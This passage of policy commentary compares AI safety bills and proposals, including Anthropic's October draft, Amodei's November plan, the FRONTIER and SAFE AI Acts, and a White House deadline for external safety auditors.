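Anthropic has taken more than one position. The Next Web reported that the draft bill it circulated in October would have let evaluators work without a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made it legally harder to block a dangerous model. Amodei's November plan, which would put evaluators inside companies and let the government stop risky training, was closer to the SAFE AI Act. In late November, OpenAI's leaders called for standards to keep people in control of AI, which is compatible with any of the three bills.

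The White House may bring in audits sooner than the SAFE AI Act would. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and officials have given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, government evaluators might not arrive until the summer of 2028.
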